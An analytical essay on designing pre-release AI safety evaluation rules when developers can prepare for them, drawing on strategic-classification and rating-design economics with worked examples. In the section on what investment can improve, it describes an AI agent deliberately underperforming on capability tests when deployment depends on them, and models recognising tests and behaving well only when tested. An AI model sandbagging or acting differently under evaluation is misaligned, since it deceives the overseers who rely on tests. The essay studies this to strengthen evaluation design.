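# Designing pre-release safety evaluation rules when developers can invest to pass them

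## Release gates and developers who prepare for them

A release gate is a rule that makes the release of an AI model depend on the outcome of an evaluation. The gate's designer is whoever sets the rule, such as a government regulator, an outside evaluator, or a governance body inside the company that built the model. Other industries have had such rules for decades. In the United States, a new drug needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a new type of aircraft needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Certified Safe* (2024), a report proposing a similar scheme for AI, uses the term "approval regulation" for a regime in which a firm may not market a product until a regulator has approved it based on experiments on that product. The American drug rule dates from 1938. The year before, a company had cleared a liquid strep medicine for sale after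 testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died.

The scheme in *Certified Safe* follows the FAA's procedure for aircraft. A developer planning a training run above a large computing threshold would first need authorisation to train. During training, the regulator and the developer would jointly list the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. The experiments and the compliance check would come after training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a looser version called "release gate regulation". Regulators would decide whether to allow deployment based on independent tests. If the tests did not show acceptable safety, regulators could demand more tests, more safeguards or further training.

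Support for mandatory pre-deployment evaluation has grown, but *United States*, Tam's November 2026 survey of American requirements, lists it among proposals that have yet to become law. Shibu's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, called for FDA-style approval in October 2026. A 2025 bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and would bar developers from deploying models unless they comply, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

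Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill that would put the burden on the government rather than the developer. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a release only by asking a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The difference matters most when a test is inconclusive, because approval regulation would hold the model back while Anthropic's draft would allow its release.

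Much of the argument over these proposals concerns how dangerous the models are and who should test them. A narrower problem is that developers can read the rule for any gate and prepare for it. In the *Certified Safe* scheme, the developer even plans the experiments.

### The order of moves

The designer announces a rule. The developer, who knows more than the designer about how safe its model is, then decides how much to invest. An evaluator tests the model, and the designer permits or refuses release. If the model is released, harm or benefit follows.

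In a Stackelberg game, one side commits before the other responds. Augias and Perez-Richet (2023) use this order in *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* to study selection by universities, grant-givers and certifying agencies. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) use it in *Strategic Classification* to study people who alter their data to satisfy an algorithm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) applies it to AI. In that game, a regulator announces minimum levels of safety, then the maker of a general-purpose model and the firms that adapt it each choose to invest or abstain.

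Five symbols are enough to describe the choices.

- *x* is the model's initial safety, before the developer responds to the rule. The developer knows it and the designer does not.
- *y* is the model's safety after investment.
- *c*(*x*, *y*) is the developer's cost of moving the model from *x* to *y*.
- *v* is the value of release to the developer.
- *b* is the break-even safety level, at which the designer is indifferent between release and refusal.

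If *p*(*y*) is the probability of approval at safety level *y*, the developer picks the *y* that maximizes *p*(*y*)·*v* − *c*(*x*, *y*). Under a pass-fail rule with threshold *t*, *p* is 0 below *t* and 1 at or above it. Augias and Perez-Richet set *v* to 1 and *b* to 0 for convenience, and let the cost grow with the square of the improvement, so each further unit of improvement costs more than the last.

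This is a drastic simplification, because safety is not a single number and a test does not measure it exactly. The economic model also has a population of applicants, whereas Belfield expects regulation to concern five to ten very large companies. The same algebra applies to a single model if the spread of *x* across the population is read as the designer's uncertainty about that model's *x*. Developers must also believe that the designer will enforce the rule. If they expect the designer to relent after a failure, they will respond to the rule they expect and not to the written one.

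### Why the rule changes what developers submit

Suppose safety runs from 0 to 100 and the break-even level is 60. Release is worth 50 million dollars to the developer, and raising a model's safety by *d* points costs *d*²/2 million dollars. A ten-point increase costs 50 million dollars, so no developer will pay for a larger one.

If developers could not respond, the right threshold would be 60, which would let through every model worth releasing and stop the rest. When they can respond, a developer starting at 52 pays 32 million to reach 60 and comes out 18 million ahead. A developer starting at 48 would have to pay 72 million, so it does not invest. Every model that starts between 50 and 60 ends up at exactly 60, where the designer gains nothing from its release. Developers already above 60 do not invest, so none of the investment benefits the designer.

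If the designer raises the threshold from 60 to 65, models that began between 55 and 65 now reach 65, five points above break-even. Models that began between 50 and 55 drop out, but the designer loses nothing because they would only have reached break-even under the old threshold. A threshold of 75 would be too high, since it would reject models that started at 62 and were safe enough to release without any investment. Augias and Perez-Richet show that the best pass-fail threshold is strictly above break-even and below break-even plus the largest improvement a developer will pay for, which here means between 60 and 70. Their proof assumes that models become no more common as initial safety rises. As investment becomes more expensive, the best threshold falls back towards break-even, where it would be if nobody could invest.

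So far, each point gained on the test has meant an equal gain in real safety. Hardt and colleagues start from the opposite case, in which preparation raises only the score. In their example, a school discovers that the number of books in a household predicts a pupil's success and admits pupils accordingly, so parents buy an attic full of unread books. With the numbers above and a threshold of 60, developers whose models start between 50 and 60 raise their scores to 60 but leave the models as unsafe as they were, so the gate approves the models it was meant to stop. To keep them out, the designer has to raise the threshold to 70, which developers can afford to reach only if their models start at 60 or above. The gate then sorts models correctly, but every developer whose model starts between 60 and 70 has spent money without making the model safer.

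Real gates face a mixture of the two cases. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) notes that the same rule can induce both changes made for the classifier and genuine improvement in the outcome it predicts. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) attributes the difference to whether the changed feature causes the outcome. Changing a causal feature can improve the outcome, while changing a feature that is only correlated with the outcome alters the correlation. A designer who calibrates a threshold on existing models measures that correlation before anyone has a reason to change the feature.

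A developer may also pass a gate by combining models that each fail it, without making any of them safer or preparing them for the tests. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) consider this case in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. Suppose a gate requires an average of 60 on each of two tests, and one model scores 90 and 40 while the other scores 40 and 90. A service that sends each request to one of the two at random averages 65 on both tests and passes. Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can deter every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one only if, among other conditions, no mixture of failing models counts as a pass. The rule most people would write first, a checklist with several separate criteria, typically breaks that condition.

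Some economic work assumes that a well-designed audit does not itself change the incentive to invest. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) makes this assumption when comparing minimum safety requirements with fines for accidents and subsidies for safety work. It is a fair simplification for comparing policies, but not for designing an audit, because the designer needs to find out how the audit affects investment.

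### What investment can improve

Evaluators run two kinds of test, and developers can prepare for each in different ways. A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice with a biological weapon or break into a computer system. A safeguard test measures whether the released product refuses such requests, including under deliberate attack. Behaviour tests, which measure whether a model acting on its own stays within its instructions, belong with safeguard tests.

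Testing a model's capabilities and testing its safeguards call for different versions of the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks developers for both the version meant for release and a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse. Testers use the helpful-only version to find out what the model could do for someone who had got past its defences, and the release version to find out how good those defences are.

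Investment mostly improves safeguards and behaviour. In the institute's example, a developer strengthens its safeguards after hearing which attacks got through. Whether this is a real improvement depends on how broad the repair is. Blocking a whole family of attacks makes the product safer in use, while blocking only the phrasing the testers tried helps the developer pass the evaluation but leaves the product little safer.

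Developers find it harder to invest in passing capability tests, because the capabilities that raise risk also make the product more valuable. The skill used to find flaws in software, for example, is also used to repair them. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which reduces risk if the skill is narrow enough. But it is much easier to lower the score by getting less out of the model than it can do. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) analyzes this strategy for an AI agent whose future deployment depends on how much capability it reveals. The agent performs at its true level unless the result affects deployment, in which case it underperforms, and does so more as the result carries more weight in the decision and as deployment becomes more valuable. In the paper the AI system is the one acting strategically, but a developer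 choosing how hard to push its model in a capability test has the same incentive.

A capability result mainly gives the designer evidence about *x*, the amount of danger that safeguards have to hold back. Safeguards and behaviour account for most of the difference between *x* and *y*. If a gate relied on capability tests alone, the developer could do little to pass it except score badly.

Models may eventually prepare for tests themselves. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of an AI system and then decides whether to deploy a second. The test is informative only to the extent that the system cannot tell which copy it is. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, weakens a gate even if the developer is honest. A careless or cynical developer could also instil it through training,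 since optimising for the test can produce a model that behaves well only when tested.

### Four things called randomness

Gate designers often ask whether the rule should be fixed or random. A gate can be random in four different ways, and it can have any of them without the others.

**A chance of approval at a given score.** Suppose a model scoring 65 has a 50 per cent chance of release, and that chance rises evenly to 90 per cent at 75. In the example above, a developer starting at 65 would now spend 2 million dollars to reach 67, whereas a fixed threshold of 65 gave it no reason to spend anything. Economists usually mean this kind of rule when they discuss random rules. Augias and Perez-Richet prove that, under their assumptions, a pass-fail rule still serves the designer better.

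A regulator might test one release in five, chosen at random, and let the others through. Passing the test then matters to the developer only one time in five. If the only consequence of failing is refusal, the most the developer will spend on safety drops from $50 million to $10 million, which buys about four and a half points of improvement instead of ten. A heavy penalty for failing could restore the incentive. Belfield discusses a related idea for computing hardware, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips to detect undeclared training runs.

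An evaluator can make rehearsal less worthwhile relative to real improvement by drawing test questions at random from a large pool. If it draws 200 questions from a pool of 10,000, the developer knows that the test is coming and what score it needs, but any question it rehearses has a 2 per cent chance of appearing on the test. Keeping a fixed test secret gives weaker protection because, as Hardt and colleagues warn, information about a secret rule can leak, and outsiders can often work out the rule from the decisions.

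**Measurement noise** is present whether or not anyone wants it. Singh and colleagues point out that a model which fails on one sample of evidence "may well pass on another". If the threshold is 65 and errors fall evenly on both sides, a model whose true level is exactly 65 passes about half the time, so a cautious developer aims higher and an impatient one resubmits if the rules allow it. Larger samples reduce the noise but don't eliminate it. A fixed threshold on a noisy score therefore already gives the developer a chance of approval that rises gradually with the model's true level, and how steeply it rises depends on the sample size.

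## Fixed threshold or a graded chance of approval

Under randomised approval, the chance of release rises with measured safety, so developers have a reason to keep investing beyond the level a fixed threshold would require. Augias and Perez-Richet prove that the designer should still use a pass-fail rule if the test measures safety exactly, all improvement is real and several further assumptions hold.

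### A worked comparison

Suppose models' starting safety levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and investment can raise a model above 1. Release is worth 1 to each developer, and raising a model from *x* to *y* costs 4(*y* − *x*)². An improvement of 0.5 costs 1, so no developer will pay for a larger one. A developer who is indifferent between investing and giving up invests. The designer gains *y* − 0.6 from each release, so it breaks even at a safety level of 0.6.

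With a threshold at 0.6, every developer starting between 0.1 and 0.6 invests just enough to reach it. Releasing a model at 0.6 is worth nothing to the designer, so the designer's whole gain comes from models that started above 0.6 and never changed. That gain averages 0.08 across all developers.

In the graded version of this example, the chance of approval rises in a straight line from zero at a safety level of 0.6 to certainty at 1.1, so each extra 0.1 of safety adds 20 percentage points. A developer whose model is in this range invests until the cost of a little more safety equals the value of the extra chance of release, which happens after an improvement of 0.25. A model that started at 0.7 now reaches 0.95 and has a 70 per cent chance of release, whereas under the threshold it stayed at 0.7. The designer's average gain almost doubles, to 0.157.

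This comparison favours the graded rule because 0.6 is a poor choice of threshold. With a threshold of 1.05, all developers who start at 0.55 or above invest to reach it, and the designer gains 0.45 from each. These are 45 per cent of all developers, so the average gain is 0.2025. Even with the best position for a graded range 0.5 wide, from about 0.54 to 1.04, the average gain is only 0.160.

| Rule | Starting levels of developers who invest | Share of models released | Designer's average gain |
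|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 90% | 0.080 |
| Chance rising from 0.6 to 1.1 | 0.475 and above | 38% | 0.157 |
| Chance rising from 0.54 to 1.04 | 0.42 and above | 44% | 0.160 |
| Threshold at 1.05 | 0.55 and above | 45% | 0.2025 |

The best graded range and the best threshold release almost the same number of models, but those released under the graded rule are less safe, with an average safety of about 0.96 against 1.05 under the threshold. The graded rule also turns away roughly a quarter of the developers who invest. Their models all ended up with safety above 0.66, so the designer would have gained from releasing them.

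The designer doesn't need to find the exact best threshold, because any threshold between about 0.81 and 1.25 beats the best graded range of this width. A narrow graded range does no harm here either. If the chance of approval climbs from 0 to 1 within 0.25, the slope is so steep that every developer who invests will invest enough to reach the top of the range, so the rule works exactly like a threshold placed there.

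### Why the best threshold lies above break-even

Raising the threshold slightly above break-even loses the designer almost nothing, because the developers who drop out would have brought no net benefit. As the threshold rises further, the designer loses more with each developer who drops out, until that loss cancels the extra safety from those who still invest.

In the example, this happens at a threshold of 1.05. Raising the threshold by another 0.01 would add 0.01 to the safety of 45 per cent of models, a gain of 0.0045. It would also drive away the 1 per cent of developers at the lower edge, who bring the designer 0.45 each, a loss of 0.0045.

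Augias and Perez-Richet state the general condition. Write *m* for the largest improvement a developer will pay for, *F* for the share of developers starting below a given level, and *f* for how densely starting levels are packed at a given point. The best threshold *t* satisfies

*t* − *b* = [*F*(*t*) − *F*(*t* − *m*)] / *f*(*t* − *m*).

The left side is the designer's gain from a developer who can only just reach the threshold. The right side is the number of developers who stop at the threshold, relative to the number at the point of giving up. With the example's numbers, the condition is *t* − 0.6 = 1.5 − *t*, which gives *t* = 1.05. When starting levels are evenly distributed and the top of the scale is far enough away, the solution is exactly *b* + *m*, an edge case that the paper's strict upper limit does not account for.

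Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 1.05 makes developers who start between 0.1 and 0.55 give up. This leaves the designer no worse off than under the lower threshold, but the designer misses a possible gain. For example, a developer starting at 0.5 could afford to reach 1.0, a level well worth releasing, but not 1.05.

If the designer could see where each model started, it could demand an improvement of 0.5 from every developer and admit all those starting at 0.1 or above. Its average gain would then be 0.405, exactly twice what the best threshold achieves, so the designer loses half of the possible gain by not knowing *x*. Measuring each model before the developer added safeguards might recover some of that gain. But if developers knew that their starting levels would set their targets, they would have a reason to start low.

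A threshold of 1.05 also commits the designer to refusing models between 0.6 and 1.05, even though the designer would gain from releasing them. If developers believe the designer will enforce the rule, the designer never has to decide on such a model, because models that start at 0.55 or above are improved to 1.05 and the rest stay below 0.55. If developers doubt it, some will stop short of 1.05 to see whether the designer approves their models anyway.

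The best threshold depends on the cost of safety work. If improvement becomes four times as expensive, so that the cost is 16(*y* − *x*)², the largest affordable improvement falls to 0.25, the best threshold falls to 0.85 and the designer's gain falls to 0.111. Some developers are better off because the threshold is lower. One starting at 0.8 now spends 0.04 on passing, down from 0.25. A developer starting at 0.58 used to pass and keep about 0.12 of the value of release, but now gives up. Augias and Perez-Richet prove that this split holds in general, with developers furthest below the threshold losing and those just under it gaining.

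### What the theorem assumes

The worked comparison covers only straight-line ranges of one width, but the theorem covers every shape, including curves, staircases and lotteries at a single level. Augias and Perez-Richet's paper was first dated March 2023, and the abstract of their November 2025 revision gives the same main result.

The assumptions about developers are strict. The cost of investment grows with the square of the improvement, using the same formula for every developer. There is no fixed cost, and making no improvement costs nothing. All developers value release equally and benefit from safety only through a better chance of release, which excludes a market that pays more for a higher rating. The designer cannot use fees or fines.

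Starting safety levels must vary continuously, and higher levels must be no more common than lower ones between the lowest level from which a developer could afford to reach break-even (0.1 in the example) and the level of the safest model. In effect, the designer's standard must lie in the upper tail of what developers build unprompted. The paper also assumes that the weakest developers could never afford to reach break-even, only to simplify the exposition.

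The designer's gain from a released model increases linearly with the model's final safety, and its gain from a refused model is zero. The designer ignores what developers spend and can approve as many models as it likes. It observes final safety exactly but not the starting level. It announces its rule in advance and keeps to it.

### How the proof works

The problem is hard because the designer could choose any function from safety levels to approval probabilities. The proof narrows this set of rules in five steps.

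1. Some rules can be discarded at once. Approving models below break-even only loses, and removing those approvals may push a few developers to invest more. A developer with a safer starting model can reach any given level more cheaply, so it never finishes below one that started behind it. Together these facts let the designer consider only rules with no chance of approval below break-even and a chance that never falls above it.

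2. The next step replaces the rule with a record of what it is worth to developers. Write the cost as γ(*y* − *x*)²/2, so that γ is 8 in the example. For each starting level *x*, let *u*(*x*) be the largest value of *xy* − *y*²/2 + *p*(*y*)/γ that the developer can obtain by choosing *y*. Apart from a change of scale and a term the developer cannot influence, this is the developer's payoff. The curve *u* is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, and its slope at *x* is the final safety level that the developer chooses. Its height and slope together give the developer's chance of approval. Choosing a rule is therefore the same as choosing a convex curve within certain limits.

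3. Augias and Perez-Richet then show that the designer's gain is itself a convex function of this curve. Blending two curves therefore never does better than the better of the two. The usual method of looking for a point where small changes make no difference fails here, because it could find a minimum. But a best curve must exist among those that are not blends of any others. The proof needs the assumption about starting levels at this point.

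4. The unblended curves have a simple form. They are made of straight stretches, where a group of developers all invest up to the same level, and stretches where developers stay where they are. They correspond to staircases, in which the chance of approval stays flat, jumps, and stays flat again. The designer can ignore smooth ramps from here on.

5. Finally, the proof compares each staircase with a single jump from 0 to 1, placed so that the same developer is the weakest one to invest. A small move from the staircase towards the single jump never reduces the designer's gain. Because the gain is convex, it cannot turn down further along the same path, so the single jump does at least as well. All that remains is to choose where to put it.

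A graded rule gets more investment than a fixed threshold does from developers whose models start out safer. But it also refuses some models that developers have already improved, and it weakens the incentive for developers whose models start out less safe. If safe starting models are no more common than less safe ones, the first group is too small for its extra investment to outweigh these losses.

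### Where the assumptions matter

The distribution of AI developers may not taper off so smoothly. Belfield expects regulation to cover a handful of companies, and it is plausible that these would consist of one leader and a group of followers.

In this example, six developers face the original costs, and the break-even level is 0.6. The leader starts at 1.0, and the five followers start at 0.2 and can reach at most 0.7. A threshold of 0.7 gains 0.1 from each follower and 0.4 from the leader, which passes without investing, for a total of 0.9. A threshold of 1.5, the highest level the leader can reach, also gains 0.9, all from the leader, because no follower can pass. No other threshold gains more.

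Now suppose the designer offers a 96 per cent chance of release at 0.689 and certain release at 1.1. The followers still invest, though the designer's gain from each drops from 0.1 to about 0.085. The leader pays 0.04 to remove a 4 per cent risk of refusal, and moves from 1.0 to 1.1. The total gain rises to 0.927. The small risk of refusal prompts the leader to make a sizeable improvement because the first units of improvement cost very little for a developer that was not investing. The advantage over the best threshold is only 3 per cent, but it shows that the assumption about starting levels matters. Augias and Perez-Richet list more general distributions and cost functions as an open problem.

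The assumption that the designer's gain rises in a straight line with safety is also doubtful for AI, where the designer may care mostly about avoiding a catastrophe and attach little value to safety beyond a certain point. Dropping this assumption seems less likely to favour graded approval, because the main attraction of a graded rule is extra investment at the top, which would then be worth less.

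A pass-fail rule remains best when other assumptions are dropped, though the threshold can change. If the designer can approve only a limited number of models, the limit works like a higher break-even level, and the threshold rises whenever more models would otherwise pass than the limit allows. If the designer also gives weight to developers' profits, the threshold falls. In the worked example, counting a developer's net gain at a quarter of the designer's own lowers the threshold from 1.05 to 0.85, and counting it at half lowers it to break-even. A government that values a thriving AI industry for its own sake should therefore set a lower threshold than one concerned only with the safety of what reaches the public, but it has no more reason to use a lottery.

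The designer does not need to be able to commit to an approval rule if an evaluator with the same aims can commit to what it will report. In this extension, the designer reads the report and then does whatever seems best. The evaluator can reproduce the best outcome by reporting only whether a model reached the threshold. In the example, the designer can infer from a failure at 1.05 that the model started below 0.55. Such models average 0.275, so the designer wants to refuse. If the evaluator published exact scores instead, a developer could stop at 0.6 and count on the designer to approve.

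### Developers with unequal means

The theorem assumes that the same improvement requires the same investment from every developer. In *Screening with Disadvantaged Agents*, Beyhaghi, Camara and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption and construct a case in which a random rule beats every threshold.

The paper's setting is school admissions. Applicants differ in skill and in how much effort they can make, which might depend on whether they have a job or a private tutor. An applicant's score is skill multiplied by effort. Admission adds 1 to an applicant's payoff, and each unit of effort subtracts 1. The school's gain from each admission is the applicant's skill minus 1.5, regardless of score. Skilled applicants have a skill of 2, and unskilled ones have a skill slightly above 1, taken here as 1.1. Some applicants can make up to 1 unit of effort, and others only up to 0.5. The paper doesn't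 specify the proportions, so suppose that each of the four combinations of skill and effort limit accounts for a quarter of applicants.

With a threshold score of 1, all the skilled applicants get in, and so do the unskilled applicants with a large budget, who spend 0.91 to get a place worth 1. The school's average gain is 0.15. Raising the threshold lowers this gain, because skilled applicants with a small budget cannot score above 1, while unskilled applicants with a large budget can reach 1.1. Any threshold that excludes the unskilled also excludes half of the skilled, and the gain falls to 0.125.

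Suppose the school leaves the required score at 1 but admits only nine in ten of those who reach it. Unskilled applicants would now have to spend 0.91 for a 90 per cent chance of admission, which is worth 1 to them, so they do not apply. Skilled applicants need to spend only 0.5, so they still apply. The school's gain rises to 0.225, close to the 0.25 it would get if it could observe skill directly.

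A graded chance of admission does better still. Suppose the chance equals the score divided by 1.1, so that a score of 1.1 guarantees admission. Unskilled applicants can then at best break even, and Beyhaghi and colleagues assume that they make no effort in that case. Skilled applicants raise their scores until they reach 1.1 or exhaust their budgets, and the gain is about 0.239. Beyhaghi and colleagues prove that with two levels of skill and any number of budgets, at least one optimal rule has this general form, in which the chance of admission rises at a rate set by the unskilled applicants' costs, with at most one jump.

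Raising the threshold excludes the applicants who run out of budget first, while lowering the chance of approval excludes those who find passing most expensive. Beyhaghi and colleagues show that when all applicants have the same budget, a threshold sorts them perfectly, so randomizing approval cannot improve the result.

For AI developers, skill would correspond to how well a company's safeguards hold up in use, and the effort budget to the engineers, computing power and time it can devote to passing the gate. A small company with strong safeguards and a large one with weak safeguards might then reach the same score. Raising the threshold enough to stop the large company would stop the small one first.

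This example differs from the theorem in more than the developers' means. In the theorem, the designer values the level a developer reaches, however the developer got there. The school values only the skill an applicant had from the start, which effort does not increase. If the school valued the score itself, it would have no reason to reject an unskilled applicant who scored 1. The counterexample therefore drops two assumptions: that applicants differ in only one respect, and that the investment is itself valuable to the designer. The second belongs to the problem of test-specific preparation. The example also has the cost of effort rise in proportion to effort, not with its square.

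When developers have unequal means, a graded rule can do better than a fixed threshold, even if all investment is real. With equal means, the ideal rule would be a single threshold at the highest level they could afford. Suppose five developers have models that all start at the break-even level of 0.6. Four small developers can each afford an improvement of up to 0.2, at a cost of 25 times its square, and one large developer can afford up to 1.0, at a cost equal to its square. A threshold of 0.8 brings all five to 0.8, for a total gain of 1.0. A threshold of 1.6 brings only the large developer up to that level, also for a gain of 1.0. A graded rule that gives an 82 per cent chance of approval at 0.78 and certain approval at 1.06 keeps the small developers in and draws the large one up to 1.06, for a total gain of about 1.05. As with the leader and its followers, the improvement over a threshold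 is small.

The larger gain in the school example depends on passing being very expensive for the applicant the school wants to exclude. A lottery deters a developer only if the chance of approval is below the share of the release's value that the developer would have to spend to pass. In the school example that share was 91 per cent, so admitting nine in ten was enough. If passing costs a large AI company a tenth of what release is worth, the chance must fall below one in ten, and developers with sound methods face the same odds. With the school's gains and losses unchanged, a flat chance of approval beats the best threshold only if the unwanted applicant would have to spend more than 60 per cent of the prize's value to pass. Frontier releases are probably worth far more to their developers than the cost of passing an evaluation, so this use of randomness is hard to recommend for them.

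Helping the disadvantaged developers directly may work better. Beyhaghi and colleagues also consider a subsidy, funded by a third party, that gives every applicant the same additional effort budget. They prove that a large enough subsidy allows perfect sorting, and in the example an extra 0.06 units is enough. Skilled applicants with a small budget can then reach 1.12, a score that would take an unskilled applicant more effort than the place is worth. A fixed threshold at 1.12 therefore admits every skilled applicant and no unskilled one, which achieves the full gain of 0.25. For a release gate, the equivalent would be public computing power or free evaluation time, offered to every developer on the same terms.

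## Rewarding safety above the minimum

A fixed threshold gives developers who are already above it no reason to invest in further safety. Randomised approval does give them a reason, but it also means refusing some improved models. The designer could instead keep the threshold and also reward safety above it, either by publishing scores so that customers can pay more for safer models, or by paying developers a premium.

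In the earlier example, release is worth 50 million dollars and raising a model's safety by *d* points costs *d*²/2 million. Suppose the threshold is 65, the evaluator publishes the exact score of every model that passes, and each point above 65 brings in another 4 million dollars of sales. A developer starting at 70 now improves its model to 74. A developer starting at 56 still stops at 65, because a tenth point of improvement would cost 9.5 million and bring in only 4 million. Publication therefore gives developers that already pass a reason to invest, which a threshold alone does not, and the designer refuses no improved model. The 4 million is an assumption, and the real figure depends on what customers believe and what they will pay for.

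### Ratings as the only reward

Xiao (2026), in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, studies a market in which developers are rewarded only through buyers' beliefs about quality. Reaching quality *q* costs a developer of ability *θ* *c*(*q*)/*θ*, so developers with higher ability can raise quality more cheaply. Only the developer knows its ability. The designer announces a rating scheme, which turns a product's quality into a published result, possibly with some randomness. Buyers see only that result and pay a price equal to the average quality they expect from it. An unrated product earns nothing because buyers assume the worst. The designer wants to maximize average quality and cannot pay or fine anyone.

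Under a pass-fail rating, buyers learn only whether a product reached a minimum quality. No developer goes beyond the minimum, because buyers would not see the difference. Buyers know this, so they value a passing product as one of exactly minimum quality. Raising the minimum therefore makes a pass more valuable, but also harder to get. Under lower censorship, buyers learn the exact quality of any product at or above the minimum and nothing about the quality of the rest.

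Suppose that ability *θ* ranges from 0.2 to 1 and that quality *q* costs a developer *q*²/(2*θ*). If the designer publishes every score, each developer chooses a quality equal to its ability. If the designer publishes only scores of 0.4 and above, developers with abilities between 0.2 and 0.4 raise their quality to 0.4, because they would otherwise earn nothing. The least able developer just breaks even, and developers with abilities above 0.4 don't change their quality. A higher minimum would drive out the least able developers and make more of the others raise their quality. The table shows the average quality under three assumptions about how common each ability is.

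| How common each ability is | Every score published | Scores published from 0.4 up | Best pass-fail rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to ability | 0.689 | 0.700 | 0.802 (minimum 1.15) |
| The same throughout | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.625 (minimum 1.00) |
| Falls in inverse proportion to ability | 0.497 | 0.545 | 0.457 (minimum 0.74) |

Xiao explains the pattern by adding a small hurdle somewhere in the range of published scores. Developers just below the hurdle choose lower quality than they would have without it, and developers just above it raise their quality to clear it. On a graph of quality against ability, the loss and the gain have equal areas, so the hurdle produces a net gain only if there are more developers above it than below it.

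If higher abilities are always at least as common as lower ones (an increasing density), hurdles remain worthwhile until the minimum is so high that nobody exceeds it. Pass-fail and lower censorship then produce the same behaviour, and Xiao proves that no other scheme, including random ones, does better. If the density is log-concave, as the bell curve is, lower censorship is the best of all schemes. A log-concave density has a single peak, after which it falls by the same or a growing percentage with each step. Lower censorship is also best for some distributions with fatter tails, including the one in the bottom row of the table.

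According to Xiao, Zapechelnyuk's *Optimal Quality Certification* (2020) showed that lower censorship is the best scheme that doesn't use chance whenever the density has a single peak. A pass-fail rating does equally well if abilities are also close enough together. With the costs used here, that means the most able developer is at most twice as able as the least. This condition could matter for frontier AI, where the few leading companies hire from the same pool of researchers. If their abilities are that close, a well-placed pass mark gets as much safety from them as exact scores would.

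### A seal for all and a report for some

Randomisation is useful when developers of middling ability are scarce compared with both the weak and the strong. Xiao's condition is that the density of ability is decreasing and sufficiently log-convex, meaning that it drops steeply at first and then levels off. Every optimal scheme then involves randomisation.

In Xiao's version, every product that meets the minimum gets a seal, and the designer publishes a detailed report on some of them, chosen at random. Buyers who see a seal without a report pay a price equal to the average quality of such products. If *p* is the chance of publication and *m* is that average, a developer with quality *q* expects to earn *pq* + (1 − *p*)*m*.

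When some reports stay unpublished, buyers may take a barely compliant product for an average one. This benefits its developer, so the designer can raise the minimum without driving out the weakest developers. The designer also makes the chance of publication depend on quality. It falls from high just above the minimum to low in the middle, and publication is certain at the top. A weak developer that improves its product lowers its risk of exposure, while a strong one that improves raises its chance of recognition. Both have more reason to invest than if every report were public. Developers in the middle have less, because buyers pay only for the average quality overall, so rewarding some improvements more means rewarding others less.

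In a worked example with abilities from 0.01 to 1, the best scheme that doesn't use chance sets the minimum at 0.02. Using chance raises the minimum to 0.038. The designer publishes a report on a product at that level about 83 per cent of the time, and its developer earns 0.072 on average, nearly twice the product's quality. Average quality across all developers rises by only 0.37 per cent. Xiao also constructs a more extreme case, in which about two thirds of developers are clustered at the very bottom of the range and the rest are spread thinly up to the top. In that case, average quality rises by 10.69 per cent.

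Even the larger gain is uncertain. A regulator facing only a few developers cannot estimate the shape of their distribution well enough to know whether chance would help. It would also have to control what buyers learn, because a developer with an excellent unpublished report would want to release it. If developers could do so, buyers would treat silence as a bad sign and pay less for the seal alone. Frontier developers already describe their test results in published system cards.

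The case for randomisation is stronger if the designer cares most about quality from the least able developers, as a regulator worried about the weakest safeguards might. Xiao shows that weighting each developer's quality by 1/*θ* makes randomisation helpful under a wider range of distributions, including some for which lower censorship would otherwise be best.

Random publication does less harm than random approval because every model that meets the standard is still released. Xiao's results can guide what to publish about models that have passed, but the threshold for release has to come from the earlier analysis of permission. Xiao's designer has no break-even level, because it values each unit of quality equally and a poor product on the market does no damage. Permission to release is also worth roughly the same to a developer wherever the threshold lies, whereas a pass in Xiao's market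 is worth only the quality that buyers infer from it.

### When effort has uncertain results

In Xiao's model, developers choose their quality exactly. In *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2026), they choose only how much effort to put in, and the evaluator sees a result that depends partly on luck. The best rating then depends on how effort changes the spread of results.

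If effort shifts the whole range of results upwards in a regular way, full publication produces the most effort. If effort makes both very good and very bad results more likely, as research often does, lower censorship is best. This gives all results below a threshold the same grade and publishes the rest exactly, because publishing bad results exactly would punish developers for trying. If effort makes results more consistent, as maintenance does, upper censorship is best. This publishes poor results exactly and gives all results above a ceiling the same top grade, because exceptional results then owe little to effort and there is little point in rewarding them separately.

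In one of Saeedi and Shourideh's examples, results follow a bell curve whose average equals effort and whose standard deviation grows with effort. When the standard deviation equals the average, the best rating does not distinguish among the lowest 56 per cent of results. Their formulas imply that this rating produces about 22 per cent more effort than full publication does.

Much safety work resembles maintenance, since testing and patching safeguards aim to prevent rare bad failures. In Saeedi and Shourideh's model, the best rating for this kind of work gives exact scores to AI models that narrowly passed and a single top grade to the rest, the reverse of lower censorship. Developing a new and unproven safety method is closer to research, so the best rating depends on the kind of work, and a designer should not assume that publishing exact scores above the minimum is always right. The results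 cover only ratings under which a better result never earns less, and they assume that a developer with no reason to change its effort slightly has no reason to change it drastically.

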